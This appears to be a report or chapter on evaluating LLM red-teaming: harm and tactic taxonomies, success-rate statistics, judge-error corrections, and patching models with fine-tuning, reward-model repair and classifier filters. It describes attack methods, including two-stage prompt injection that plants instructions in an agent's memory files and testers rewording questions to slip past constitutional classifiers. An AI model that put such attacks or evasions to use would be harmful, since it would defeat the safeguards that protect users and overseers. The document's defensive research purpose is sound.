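This produced about 128,000 questions, or roughly 57 for each descriptor. The even spread keeps GPT-3.5 from concentrating most of the test on a few subjects. It also means that finding no failures for a descriptor is some evidence that the target handles it well. That evidence is only limited, because a target that fails 5% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 57 questions without failing.

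Sampling evenly across descriptors doesn't give each kind of harm equal weight, because a harm with more descriptors gets more questions. If disinformation had twelve descriptors and phishing had one, disinformation would get twelve times as many questions, though nobody had decided that it was twelve times as important. The list of social groups that HARM reuses for bias has nearly 600 descriptors, so bias would account for about a quarter of the test if every descriptor in HARM had the same number of questions.

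An even spread of questions across descriptors also does not reflect how often people make each kind of request or how much damage the replies could do. Questions about different descriptors can be nearly identical, since GPT-3.5 may change only one word. A question built around one word is more likely to ask for a fact or a text than for a coordinated plan.

HARM also uses its questions to open longer conversations, in which a second model, trained on the human attacks, asks the follow-up questions. In a test with 2,000 opening questions, the average safety scores of four of the six target models fell from each round to the next over five rounds. The list still determined the subject of each opening question, which Zhang and colleagues expect to reduce mode collapse.

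*SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) refines the list of harms before generating any requests. Its system, SAGE, starts with 6 categories and 32 subcategories from an earlier benchmark, ALERT, and has a language model split each subcategory into finer ones. The paper gives the number of finer categories as 279 in its abstract and 320 in its main text. For each one, the model writes five instructions for each of four text formats, such as an article or a social media post. A model without effective safeguards writes the texts, and another model extracts nine kinds of request from each text. With 279 finer categories, one pass gives 279 × 4 × 5 × 9 = 50,220 requests, close to the 51,000 that the researchers report.

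The system uses articles because an article about a crime mentions stages and materials that the list does not, and the system can turn these into separate requests. For a phishing campaign, the requests might cover the choice of victims, the web page and the follow-up. Each request would still cover only one part, so a target could fail on every part without ever being asked for the whole plan.

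SAGE's results show how the score depends on how finely a list divides harms. SAGE counts a category as broken if even one request in it succeeds. It reports successes in more than 27 of the 32 subcategories (84%) but in more than 58 of the 279 finer ones (21%). If the test used all 51,000 requests, a target that complied with one request in 800, at random, would fail in almost the same proportions, about 86% of the subcategories and 20% of the finer categories. GPT-4o's reported failure in 100% of the subcategories could therefore reflect a very low rate of failure per request.

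### A separate list for tactics

Putting harms and tactics in one list creates entries that overlap. A phishing request framed as a play would belong under both "phishing" and "role play". Separate lists avoid this. They're also shorter, since twelve harms and eight kinds of tactic take 20 entries, while a single list would need 96 to describe every combination.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, drew up the tactic list that MLCommons uses. It has four families, divided into eight categories and then 17 mechanisms. Each attack counts only under its dominant mechanism, so the counts add up to the number of attacks, and readers can easily check which mechanisms a test has left out.

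Damianakis and Psounis allow several labels instead. Their taxonomy of prompt injections, PIAtlas, has six classes, divided into techniques and sub-techniques. When they applied it to thousands of published attacks, they found that most combined several techniques. A single label would record only one of these, and if a developer made the model resist that technique, the attack might still work because of another. A single label is more convenient for measuring coverage, but several labels better explain why an attack succeeded.

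The two lists also apply to different attacks. The MLCommons taxonomy covers single user messages and excludes instructions hidden in outside material, while PIAtlas covers injections from users or documents. A third list, in *Guarding the Guardrails*, has seven families. A claim to have tested "all the tactics" is therefore unclear unless the list is named.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues show why it is worth recording both the hazard and the attack tactic. They tested eight open models on 11 hazards, first with plain requests and then with 11 attacks. Under attack, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 14.8% to 22.7% across hazards. It varied more across tactic categories, with four between 12.0% and 14.9% and the most effective at 35.7%.

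The hazard figures alone would also give the wrong impression of violent crimes, because the models' good record there depended heavily on how the request was worded. Only 1.6% of replies to plain requests (three out of 192) were unsafe, but the share rose to 16.7% under attack. For sexual content, the unsafe share fell slightly, from 20.3% to 17.7%.

### The case for a fixed list

The strongest argument for keeping the same entries from one test to the next is that the results can be compared. Maple, Yucel and colleagues point out that SORRY-Bench, SALAD-Bench and JailbreakBench each define their own hazards, so a result for a hazard in one benchmark doesn't carry over to another. Benchmarks also differ in how they score replies. HarmBench reports whether each attack succeeded, using classifiers trained for the purpose, while StrongREJECT also scores how specific and convincing the reply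 is.

But a shared list isn't enough to make the results of two tests comparable. In an earlier MLCommons test, attacks lowered the share of safe replies by 19.8 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 points in the new one. Both tests used the AILuminate hazards, but the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed, and the researchers warn against interpreting the smaller drop as progress.

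The judge's verdicts call for particular caution. On replies that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of replies in the main test, even if all of them had been harmless. It flagged 18.7% under attack, so its error rates in the main test must have been different, and nobody knows whether they were the same for every hazard.

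A published list also makes the operator accountable for what the test leaves out. Maple, Yucel and colleagues excluded specialised advice from their attacks, reasoning that the standard requires only a disclaimer, which someone trying to defeat a model's safeguards would ignore. That is sensible for medical or financial advice, but the exclusion also removed the only AILuminate hazard that mentions elections. Because the list is public, outsiders can see this omission and object to it.

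MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official requests in its benchmark secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Outsiders can therefore see that the benchmark covers nonviolent crimes, but they can't find out how many of the official requests concern phishing.

### Blind spots and dated boundaries

A list can leave out a kind of harm because the test was not designed to find it. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the benchmark consists of single requests and replies and excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction. Collecting the parts of a phishing campaign in separate conversations is therefore outside its scope, however many harms the list includes.

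The judge may miss the same harms as the list. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports that MLCommons used Llama Guard, adapted to its own taxonomy, as the judge for the trial version of the benchmark. This adaptation makes the verdicts match the list's entries, but harms that the list omits can go undetected, as they could with Llama Guard 2 in *Active Attacks*.

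Boundaries between categories also go out of date as AI systems change. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes the second version of the company's security taxonomy, which merges prompt injection and jailbreaks and adds failures by agents that act on their own. These changes may be improvements, but jailbreak counts from the two versions can't be compared directly.

Making the list longer only partly helps. SAGE's finer categories divide subjects that ALERT already had, and splitting subcategories is an unreliable way to find a subject the list lacks altogether. Rainbow Teaming's grid has the same limitation.

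### Combining the list with clusters

The two methods make different mistakes, so an operator can use each to check the other. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues built their tactic list in a similar way, by drafting a structure, revising it against examples and repeating both steps until it stopped changing. For harms, the procedure could be:

1. Write the entries before the search starts, including the excluded cases and the overlap rules.
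2. Have several people label the same sample of attacks separately. Rewrite the entries they disagree about.
3. Label every successful attack by harm and, separately, by tactic. Allow "none of these" as an answer. Label a campaign as a whole instead of labelling each message.
4. Cluster the attacks that fit no entry.
5. Cluster the attacks within each broad entry too.
6. Have people read each cluster and decide whether it needs a new entry, a change to an existing one, or a correction to the judge.
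7. Give the revised list a version number, and relabel the old attacks.

The third step will fail if labellers force every attack into an entry on the list. A "None of these" option lets them avoid this, and serves the same purpose as Ganguli and colleagues' "Other" tag.

The fifth step is easy to forget, but it matters because attacks that fit no entry reveal only the harms that the list misses completely. With AILuminate's hazards, for example, a new kind of phishing would be sorted into nonviolent crimes, so it wouldn't appear among the attacks that fit no entry. Clustering within nonviolent crimes might show that most of the successful attacks there are phishing plans, which would justify giving phishing its own entry.

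Both steps need some care with the embeddings. Damianakis and Psounis clustered attacks without using their labels and compared the clusters with the PIAtlas taxonomy. When they instructed the embedding model to represent how an attack was built rather than what it asked for, agreement with the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and perfect. Agreement was clearly lower without the instruction. To find missing harms, an operator would instead instruct the model to represent what an attack asked for. Halfway agreement is enough to suggest new entries, but not to assign attacks without human checks.

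Before a cluster is added to the list, the operator should check that the same kind of request turns up in another search, preferably with different seed prompts, because the cluster may consist of one successful attack and its variants. People should also be able to apply the new entry's definition consistently. Removing an entry needs a reason too, and a lack of recent successes is a bad one, since the attacker may have stopped trying that kind of request.

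Suppose that a search against one target produces 200 successful attacks, of which 140 fit AILuminate's hazards. The other 60 might form these groups:

| Attacks left over | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Comments to post under invented names | 25 | New entry for disinformation |
| False information about how to vote | 15 | The same new entry |
| Harmless medical questions | 12 | Remove them and correct the judge |
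| Requests with nothing in common | 8 | Keep them for the next search |

People, not the clustering algorithm, would have to decide that the first two groups both belong under disinformation.

After the revision, disinformation accounts for 40 of the 188 remaining attacks, or 21%. Under the old list it accounted for none, though the target hasn't changed. If the operator relabels the attacks from earlier searches using the new list, the added entry won't itself cause a later increase or decrease. But those searches may have found too few disinformation attacks for a fair comparison, since nobody had a reason to look for them under the old list. In that case, the operator would also have to run the new tests on the old version of the model.

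## Deciding which categories to repair first

The category with the largest number of successful attacks is not necessarily the one to repair first. That number depends on how often the attacker tried that kind of request and how readily the judge flags the replies, as well as on how weak the target is.

### Counts and success rates

In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, four search methods each found between 12 and 47 failures in the same model with the same number of queries. Timm, Struppek and colleagues show in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, that the search method matters just as much with newer models. They combined known tactics in 1,500 ways. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. A combination counted as a finding if it got harmful replies to at least 75% of the requests in one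 of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

The random search produced 63 findings for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's smaller set produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Grok had three and a half times as many findings as Gemini in the first search and less than twice as many in the second, so how much weaker it looks depends on the search. Neither search found anything for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

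Average success rates were more consistent between the two searches, which ranked the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). Some of that agreement is unsurprising because both searches drew on the same pool of tactics. Dividing successes by attempts removes the effect of how often an attacker tries each domain, but it doesn't correct for differences in how well the attacker makes each kind of request. A target may therefore look strong on disinformation only because the attacker's requests for it are clumsy.

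### What a ranking needs

The success rate is the first thing to consider when choosing which category to repair, but a category can have one rate for plain requests and another under attack. In the tests by Maple and colleagues, sexual content had the highest share of unsafe replies to plain requests, intellectual property had the highest share under attack, and violent crimes had the largest increase from plain requests to attacks. The plain rate is the better guide to casual misuse, while the rate under attack is more useful for judging the risk from determined attackers.

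Neither rate describes typical requests, because Maple and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 models, and then favoured those that most of the models had handled safely. A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for this kind of selection.

A ranking should also account for severity, which depends on how many people a harmful reply could hurt, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Wei and colleagues weight each category and rank individual findings by severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Novelty is useful to researchers but should not affect the order of repairs, since an old weakness does as much damage as a new one.

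Priority also depends on how often people attempt the misuse and how much the model adds to what they could do anyway. Anyone can write a threatening note, but researching 500 employees and writing to each of them takes weeks without help. Published success rates mostly do not measure this added help. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful replies were accurate, and labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked.

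These four factors can be multiplied:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × severity × share of the harm that the model adds.

Developers have to weigh the harm a patch prevents against the legitimate requests it blocks. Suppose that each month people make 1,000 harmful requests for phishing plans, 12% of which succeed, and 50,000 similar but harmless requests for help with staff exercises and marketing. A patch that stops 90% of the successes and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless requests would prevent 108 phishing plans a month and block 1,000 legitimate requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a phishing plan does and how easily the people refused can get help elsewhere.

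### An invented example

Suppose a test of one target gives these results:

| Category | Successes | Tests | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing plans | 30 | 200 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| Disinformation plans | 12 | 40 | 30% | 18.1% to 45.4% |
| Violent threats | 4 | 400 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.5% |

These are Wilson intervals, which Timm and colleagues also use. For a rate *p* in *n* tests, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

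(*p* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/4*n*<sup>2</sup>)) / (1 + *z*<sup>2</sup>/*n*).

The simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when successes are rare. With no successes, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the target could never fail.

Phishing has the most successes, but disinformation has the highest success rate. Disinformation's rate is probably higher than phishing's even though their intervals overlap between 18.1% and 20.6%, because a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 31 percentage points. With 40 tests, the size of the difference can't be estimated precisely.

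Forty tests provide less evidence if they are variants of each other. If the attacker wrote ten versions of each of four seed prompts, and results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.3, the 40 tests provide about as much evidence as 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 11, independent tests.

The table adds invented figures for the other factors. Severity runs from 1 to 5, and the ranges in the last column come only from the intervals above.

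| Category | Attempts a month | Severity | Share the model adds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing plans | 1,000 | 3 | 0.2 | 90 (64 to 124) |
| Disinformation plans | 200 | 5 | 0.2 | 60 (36 to 91) |
| Violent threats | 2,000 | 4 | 0.1 | 8 (3 to 20) |

More tests are worth running if their results could change what the developer does. More tests on phishing probably wouldn't change that, because even the low end of its range is above the central figure for disinformation. The developer can start on the phishing patch, provided that its effect on legitimate users is acceptable.

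Disinformation needs more tests before a patch. Its expected harm could be well below that of phishing or about the same, and 12 successes provide few examples for building a patch. If another 160 tests had the same success rate, the interval for that rate would narrow to between 24.1% and 36.7%.

Violent threats would still rank last even at the top of their range, so another 400 tests would be a poor use of money. Someone should still read the replies to the four successful attacks. If all four used the same tactic, a small repair might stop them.

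### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far the example has assumed that every flagged reply is harmful. Two numbers describe how far a judge departs from this. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. The earlier formula for the expected rate used the same quantities, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to rearrange it to recover the true rate:

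true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. With an observed rate of 15%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, it gives a corrected rate of 0.10 / 0.85, or about 11.8%. That means about 21 of the 30 replies flagged in the 200 phishing tests were harmful and 9 were false alarms, while the judge missed 2 or 3 other harmful replies.

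Correcting for the same judge's errors would lower the disinformation rate only slightly, from 30% to 29.4%. For violent threats, the correction gives −4.7%, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies would have flagged about 20 of the 400, but this one flagged only 4. Its specificity must be higher for threats than for phishing, so the developer needs separate error rates for each category.

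The error rates that Maple and colleagues measured for their judge have the same problem, since the correction gives −42% when applied to their main test. The error rates came from 859 labelled replies to only 15 seed prompts. Some of the replies came from models outside the main test, two of the attacks were missing, and one person labelled most of the replies. Maple and colleagues also found that the labels varied more with the model that wrote the reply than with the person labelling it, which is a good reason to label replies from the target itself.

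*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing error rates from one model on another assumes that the judge errs equally often on both. It also points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and a one-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by five points.

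*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also estimates the judge's error rates, using replies that people have labelled, and a small sample can make these estimates imprecise. If a judge passes 95 of 100 harmless replies, the 95% interval for its specificity is about 89% to 98%. With the observed phishing rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 0.90, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, before counting uncertainty from the 200 tests.

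*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to combine these uncertainties. The study used a model to decide whether reviewers of scientific papers had made similar points. The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of whole papers and a new pair of error rates. In red teaming, the equivalent of sampling whole papers would be to sample whole groups of attacks that share a seed prompt.

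*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a correction that takes less work. It multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. In the phishing example, people confirmed 21 of 30 flagged replies, so the rate falls from 15% to 10.5%. This correction only requires people to read a sample of flagged replies in each category, but it doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed.

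If a judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true success rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, warns that a reported rate of 0% doesn't even put an upper limit on the true rate unless people check some of the replies. A category with no recorded successes should therefore stay on the list until someone has read a sample of its unflagged replies.

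### How accurate judges are

The most encouraging recent results come from *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which tested six widely used judges on the same human-labelled replies. On a set of 400, the best judge, JADES, agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the unsuccessful replies as successful. JADES breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. This seems well suited to campaign requests, where a reply can supply the messages but leave out the schedule. The researchers who built JADES also created the set of 400, but JADES came first on a second set too.

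Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when successful attacks are rare. The second set had 73 successful attacks among 330 replies, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time. One of the six judges reached 85.5% accuracy, yet more than a third of the replies it flagged were not successful attacks.

False alarm rates also vary widely between judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models as judges of conversations between people and AI companions, and the models flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. These figures don't measure how many harmful conversations a judge misses, and a judge can have a low false alarm rate because it rarely flags anything.

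Few studies break judging errors down by category. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judging with human labels on 600 replies. Overall, it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest. It missed 33% in biology but only 11.4% in hacking. False alarms were highest for chemical threats, at 7.6%, and below 3% elsewhere. If we ignore false alarms, an observed success rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 15% in biology and 11% in hacking, so correcting for missed successes could change how the two categories rank.

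These error rates may not carry over to an ordinary test. Two-thirds of the labelled sample was split evenly between flagged and unflagged replies, but most tests produce far more unflagged ones. Every missed success is an unflagged reply, so the true share of misses is probably higher. The labellers were also red-teamers, not specialists in biology or chemistry.

The evidence on disinformation is thinner and more worrying. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested three generations of Meta's Llama Guard on 669,280 requests for misinformation. The first two typically flagged under 10% of the requests, and the third flagged 30% to 50% in most cases. Many of the requests didn't fit any of the classifier's harm categories. The study classified requests, not replies, so it doesn't directly measure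 a judge's sensitivity.

Errors by the judge could badly distort a ranking. Suppose the judge in the invented example caught only 40% of harmful disinformation replies and flagged 5% of harmless ones. The observed rate of 30% would then mean a true rate of about 71%, and expected harm would rise from 60 to 143, far above the figure for phishing. Before running 160 more disinformation tests, the developer should have people label the replies from the 40 already done.

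*A Coin Flip for Safety* also provides a set of requests on which judges are more consistent. Using only those would make success rates more reliable, but it could remove the kinds of request, such as propaganda, whose rates are most in doubt.

### Covered is not safe

A ranking can only include categories that the search has reached. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks which categories it has reached while it tests AI agents. These agents store instructions, memories and skills in files and reload them for later tasks. All the attacks are prompt injections, and they come in two stages. In the "inject" stage, the attack uses outside material, such as a web page, to try to get a malicious instruction into the files. In the "trigger" stage, the instruction is already in the files, and the system tests whether the agent acts on it.

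Li and colleagues' system sorts attacks by nine risks, such as stealing credentials or destroying data, and 12 strategies, which this report calls tactics. That makes 108 pairs for each stage. They say that without guidance, a generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairs. The system therefore counts the attacks collected for each pair and has a language model summarise the recurring scenarios and phrasings. It then tells the attacker to favour the neglected pairs and avoid the recurring patterns.

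Within the first 500 successful attacks, the system had reached all nine risks and all 12 strategies, but 12 well-chosen attacks could do the same. Coverage of the 108 possible pairs of risk and strategy is more informative. The system had reached more than 95 pairs (about 88%) in the trigger stage and more than 65 (about 60%) in the inject stage.

In these figures, a pair counts as covered once an attack on it has succeeded, so a covered pair is a known weakness. For each of the roughly 40 pairs still missing from the inject stage, the agent may resist attacks, or the attacker may not have written a good one yet.

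In other tests, a cell counts as covered after a single attempted attack, so it is easy to mistake a cell with no successes for a safe one. After five failed attempts, the 95% interval for the attack success rate still extends to 43%. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 73 failures in a row, or nearly 8,000 attempts across 108 cells. Those attempts would also need to differ from one another.

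Results for one agent may not apply to another. Li and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro both to write the attacks and to run the agent they were tested on, and they kept only the attacks that worked, so a weakness found only in another model would not enter the collection. When they ran a fixed set of 330 cases on other systems, the results varied widely by type of risk. NemoClaw, an agent built with security in mind, failed 48.7% of the inject tests overall but 83.3% of those involving destructive actions.

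AutoRedClaw avoids some of the judge's errors by checking what the agent did, for example whether a file that the attacker wanted deleted still exists. A developer could also check the actions of an agent that sends phishing e-mails. But a written phishing plan changes no files, so a person or an automated judge still has to read it.

### How often people make the request

The numbers of attempts in the invented example are the hardest figures to replace with real data. An attacker model's requests don't show how often people make such requests, and published cases of phishing and influence operations cover only accounts that a company caught and chose to describe. The best source is the provider's record of conversations, but there are far too many conversations to read, and reading them would invade users' privacy.

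Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, can avoid both problems. A model summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries, and a model names and describes the groups. Analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations, and the system leaves out groups that come from too few accounts. Clio can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, although none of their conversations broke the rules when read alone.

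The minimum group size protects users, but it can hide rare misuse, such as a disinformation campaign that one person plans from a single account. The summaries also can't include a purpose that the user concealed, so a thief who asks for a staff phishing exercise would be grouped with security departments. The data cover only one company's users, and people who expect a refusal may go to another provider or run a model on their own computer.

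Existing safeguards also distort the frequencies. When one person rewrites a refused request ten times, it can look like ten separate attempts. Counting accounts as well as conversations would help with this. Another person may give up after the first refusal and never ask for the rest of the plan.

When a type of request is rare, a classifier's false positives can far outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations ask for a phishing plan, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 10,000 conversations, of which only 90 would be real requests. A developer who used that count without checking it would overestimate the number of phishing requests about a hundredfold.

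Rough frequencies can still settle part of a ranking. With the corrected success rates of 11.8% for phishing and 29.4% for disinformation, the expected harm in the invented example is about 71 and 59 respectively. Disinformation would rank first if people attempted it 240 times a month instead of 200, and few providers could measure attempts that precisely. Violent threats would need almost nine times as many attempts to overtake phishing, so a crude estimate is enough to leave them until last.

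## Patching by category and testing again

Phishing plans came first in the invented ranking, so the developer starts there, with about 21 harmful replies from 200 tests. A patch is a change to the model or its filters meant to stop a known kind of failure. A full round of repair goes like this:

1. Find out why the target gave the harmful replies.
2. Write down how it should answer such requests.
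3. Collect more attacks, along with harmless requests that resemble them, and set some of both aside.
4. Patch the model or its filters without using the requests set aside.
5. Test the patched system on those requests.
6. Run a new search against it.
7. Keep the attacks and the harmless requests, and rerun them whenever the system changes.

A bad result in step 5 or 6 sends the developer back to an earlier step.

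### Finding the cause

People should read the 21 replies and record which tactic each request used and what each reply supplied, such as a pretext, a schedule or a way to store passwords. If 15 of the 21 requests claimed to be for staff training, the weakness is narrower than "phishing", because the target complies on the basis of the stated purpose, regardless of what the plan does after a click. If the requests had no tactic in common, the developer would have to train the target to recognise the plans themselves.

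The fault may also be outside the target. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores replies so that reinforcement learning can make high-scoring replies more common. If the reward model gives phishing plans high scores, later training with it can undo a repair to the chatbot.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, test the two together. For each attack, their attacker model also writes one harmful reply and one safe reply. The target answers the attack and a judge grades the answer, while the reward model scores the prepared replies. The results show what needs repair:

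| Target's answer | Reward model's score for harmful content | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | High | The reward model |
| Harmful | Low | The target |
| Harmful | High | Both |

The last case is the most serious, since more training with the same reward model would reinforce the harmful answers.

### Describing the right answer

An instruction to refuse everything about phishing would also block security departments, so the developer can instead start from the category's definition, which makes an exception for staff exercises. The developer also has to decide how the target should handle unclear requests. If a request doesn't specify what happens after someone clicks the link, for example, the target could plan an exercise in which the link leads to an explanatory page, and leave out any way to collect passwords. A thief could still ask for the exercise and replace that page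 with one that collects passwords, as in the matched requests described earlier. No patch that works from the text alone will prevent that.

Developers can also use written rules of this kind to generate training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A similar list for phishing might permit lessons on recognising fake login pages and restrict plans for collecting passwords. A language model then writes training examples of each kind.

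The most useful harmless examples differ from the attacks only in what makes the attacks harmful. *ReSI*, a repair system described below, can pair each harmful request with a harmless one that follows the same attack pattern. Without the harmless requests, the target may learn to refuse any request that mentions phishing or claims to be for training.

The developer has to keep some of these requests out of the patch and save them for testing. If the attacker wrote ten versions of one seed prompt, all ten belong on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test would mostly measure memorization of the training data. The developer should also keep a few tactics out of the patch completely.

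### Changing the model

In February 2022, Perez and colleagues listed four remedies for the failures that their attacker had found:

- Block phrases that often occur in harmful replies.
- Find the offensive training data that the model quoted, and leave it out when training later models.
- Add an example of the right behaviour to the model's instructions.
- Train the model to make its original harmful reply less likely.

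These fixes suited a chatbot that insulted people and repeated its training data, but they fit phishing plans less well. A plan may contain no phrase worth blocking, and the model composes it instead of copying it from one source. Adding an example to the instructions is quick, but an attacker can try to override the instructions. Making one harmful reply less likely may leave the model just as likely to give the same plan in other words.

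Most patches to the model now use one of two kinds of training. One is fine-tuning, in which the developer shows the model requests with suitable replies and adjusts its parameters to make those replies more likely. The replies can be plain refusals, as in *Active Attacks*. Refusals are easy to produce but don't teach the model what it may still help with. Replies that give only the permitted help do teach this, but someone has to check that they don't hand over most of a phishing plan in harmless-looking pieces.

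Reinforcement learning can train a target as well as an attacker. One reward scheme that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, include among their methods works as follows:

reward for a harmful request = *S*

reward for a harmless request = *S* × *C*

*S* is 1 if the reply is safe and 0 if not, and *C* is 1 if the reply does everything the user asked and 0 if not. Refusing a harmless request therefore earns no reward, so the model can't do well by refusing everything. The scheme depends on the judge that sets *S*. If that judge passes phishing plans that look like office memos, training will reward the model for writing them.

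### Repairing the reward model too

Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first and then use it to train the target. They fine-tune the reward model on the pairs of replies it had scored wrongly, together with general examples of helpful answers and examples of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They then train the target on the attacks that had worked against it, mixed with the same two kinds of examples.

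*ARES* tested this on Qwen3 1.7B, a small model already trained to be helpful. It trained the model on 4,000 examples from its own search. For comparison, it gave a copy of the model the same two-stage training with a general set of 10,800 safety examples.

| Test | Before safety training | General safety data | *ARES* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies on HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe replies on StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 97% |
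| Safe replies on PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 80% | 77% | 82% |

The model mostly regained general knowledge it had before, because it had scored 57% before its helpfulness training. The safety gains look more substantial, and some of them probably come from repairing the reward model. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the target, using 3,000 successful attacks, 86% of its replies on HarmBench were safe. When they also repaired the reward model, using only 2,000 examples, 91% were safe.

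*ARES* searches topics that include illegal acts and disinformation, but its scores average over many kinds of harm, so they can't show how well the repair worked on phishing plans. Liang and colleagues also limited the search to single text messages, which leaves out a campaign that a user plans over a long conversation.

### Filters around the model

A filter leaves the model as it is and blocks some of the requests or replies. This makes it quicker to change, since the developer can retrain a small classifier without touching the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues built theirs in five steps:

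1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category in the constitution, and both harmful and harmless replies.
2. Other models translate, rephrase and disguise these examples to add variety.
3. An automated attacker writes more attacks, using descriptions of known tactics.
4. The researchers add a large collection of ordinary, harmless conversations.
5. They fine-tune one classifier for requests and another for replies. The second updates its score with every new token and can stop a reply partway through.

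The first version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively tried to get answers to ten such questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for practical use.

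For the second version, which covered only chemical weapons, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content and adjusted the thresholds. In automated tests, the model blocked 95% of unfamiliar attacks with the filters and 14% without them. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

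The human testers mostly succeeded by exploiting the scoring. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long replies that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. A judge of phishing plans could have the same problem if it gave points for mentioning a pretext, a schedule and a web page, because an honest marketing plan might mention all three.

#### Reading the request and the reply together

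The 2025 filters checked the request and the reply separately, so an attacker could get a reply that looked harmless by itself. This weakness matters more for campaign requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with one classifier that checks each part of the reply alongside the request. A phishing plan often needs this kind of check because its schedule and messages may look like marketing until one reads the user's request.

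The new classifier cost half as much again to run as the old pair, so the researchers made it cheaper in two stages. They first put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checked everything and passed on only the suspicious tenth. Then they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing:

score = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

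Here **a** is the list of the chatbot's internal values at a given token, **w** and *b* are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. The probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, though the opening of a harmful reply may be innocent. The researchers therefore designed the training to penalize the probe only slightly for scoring an innocent opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not block a reply. A phishing filter would need something similar, because a phishing plan may open with ordinary advice about choosing an audience.

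The researchers then paid people to attack each design with eight questions about weapons. They recorded a serious weakness when a single method got detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
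| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

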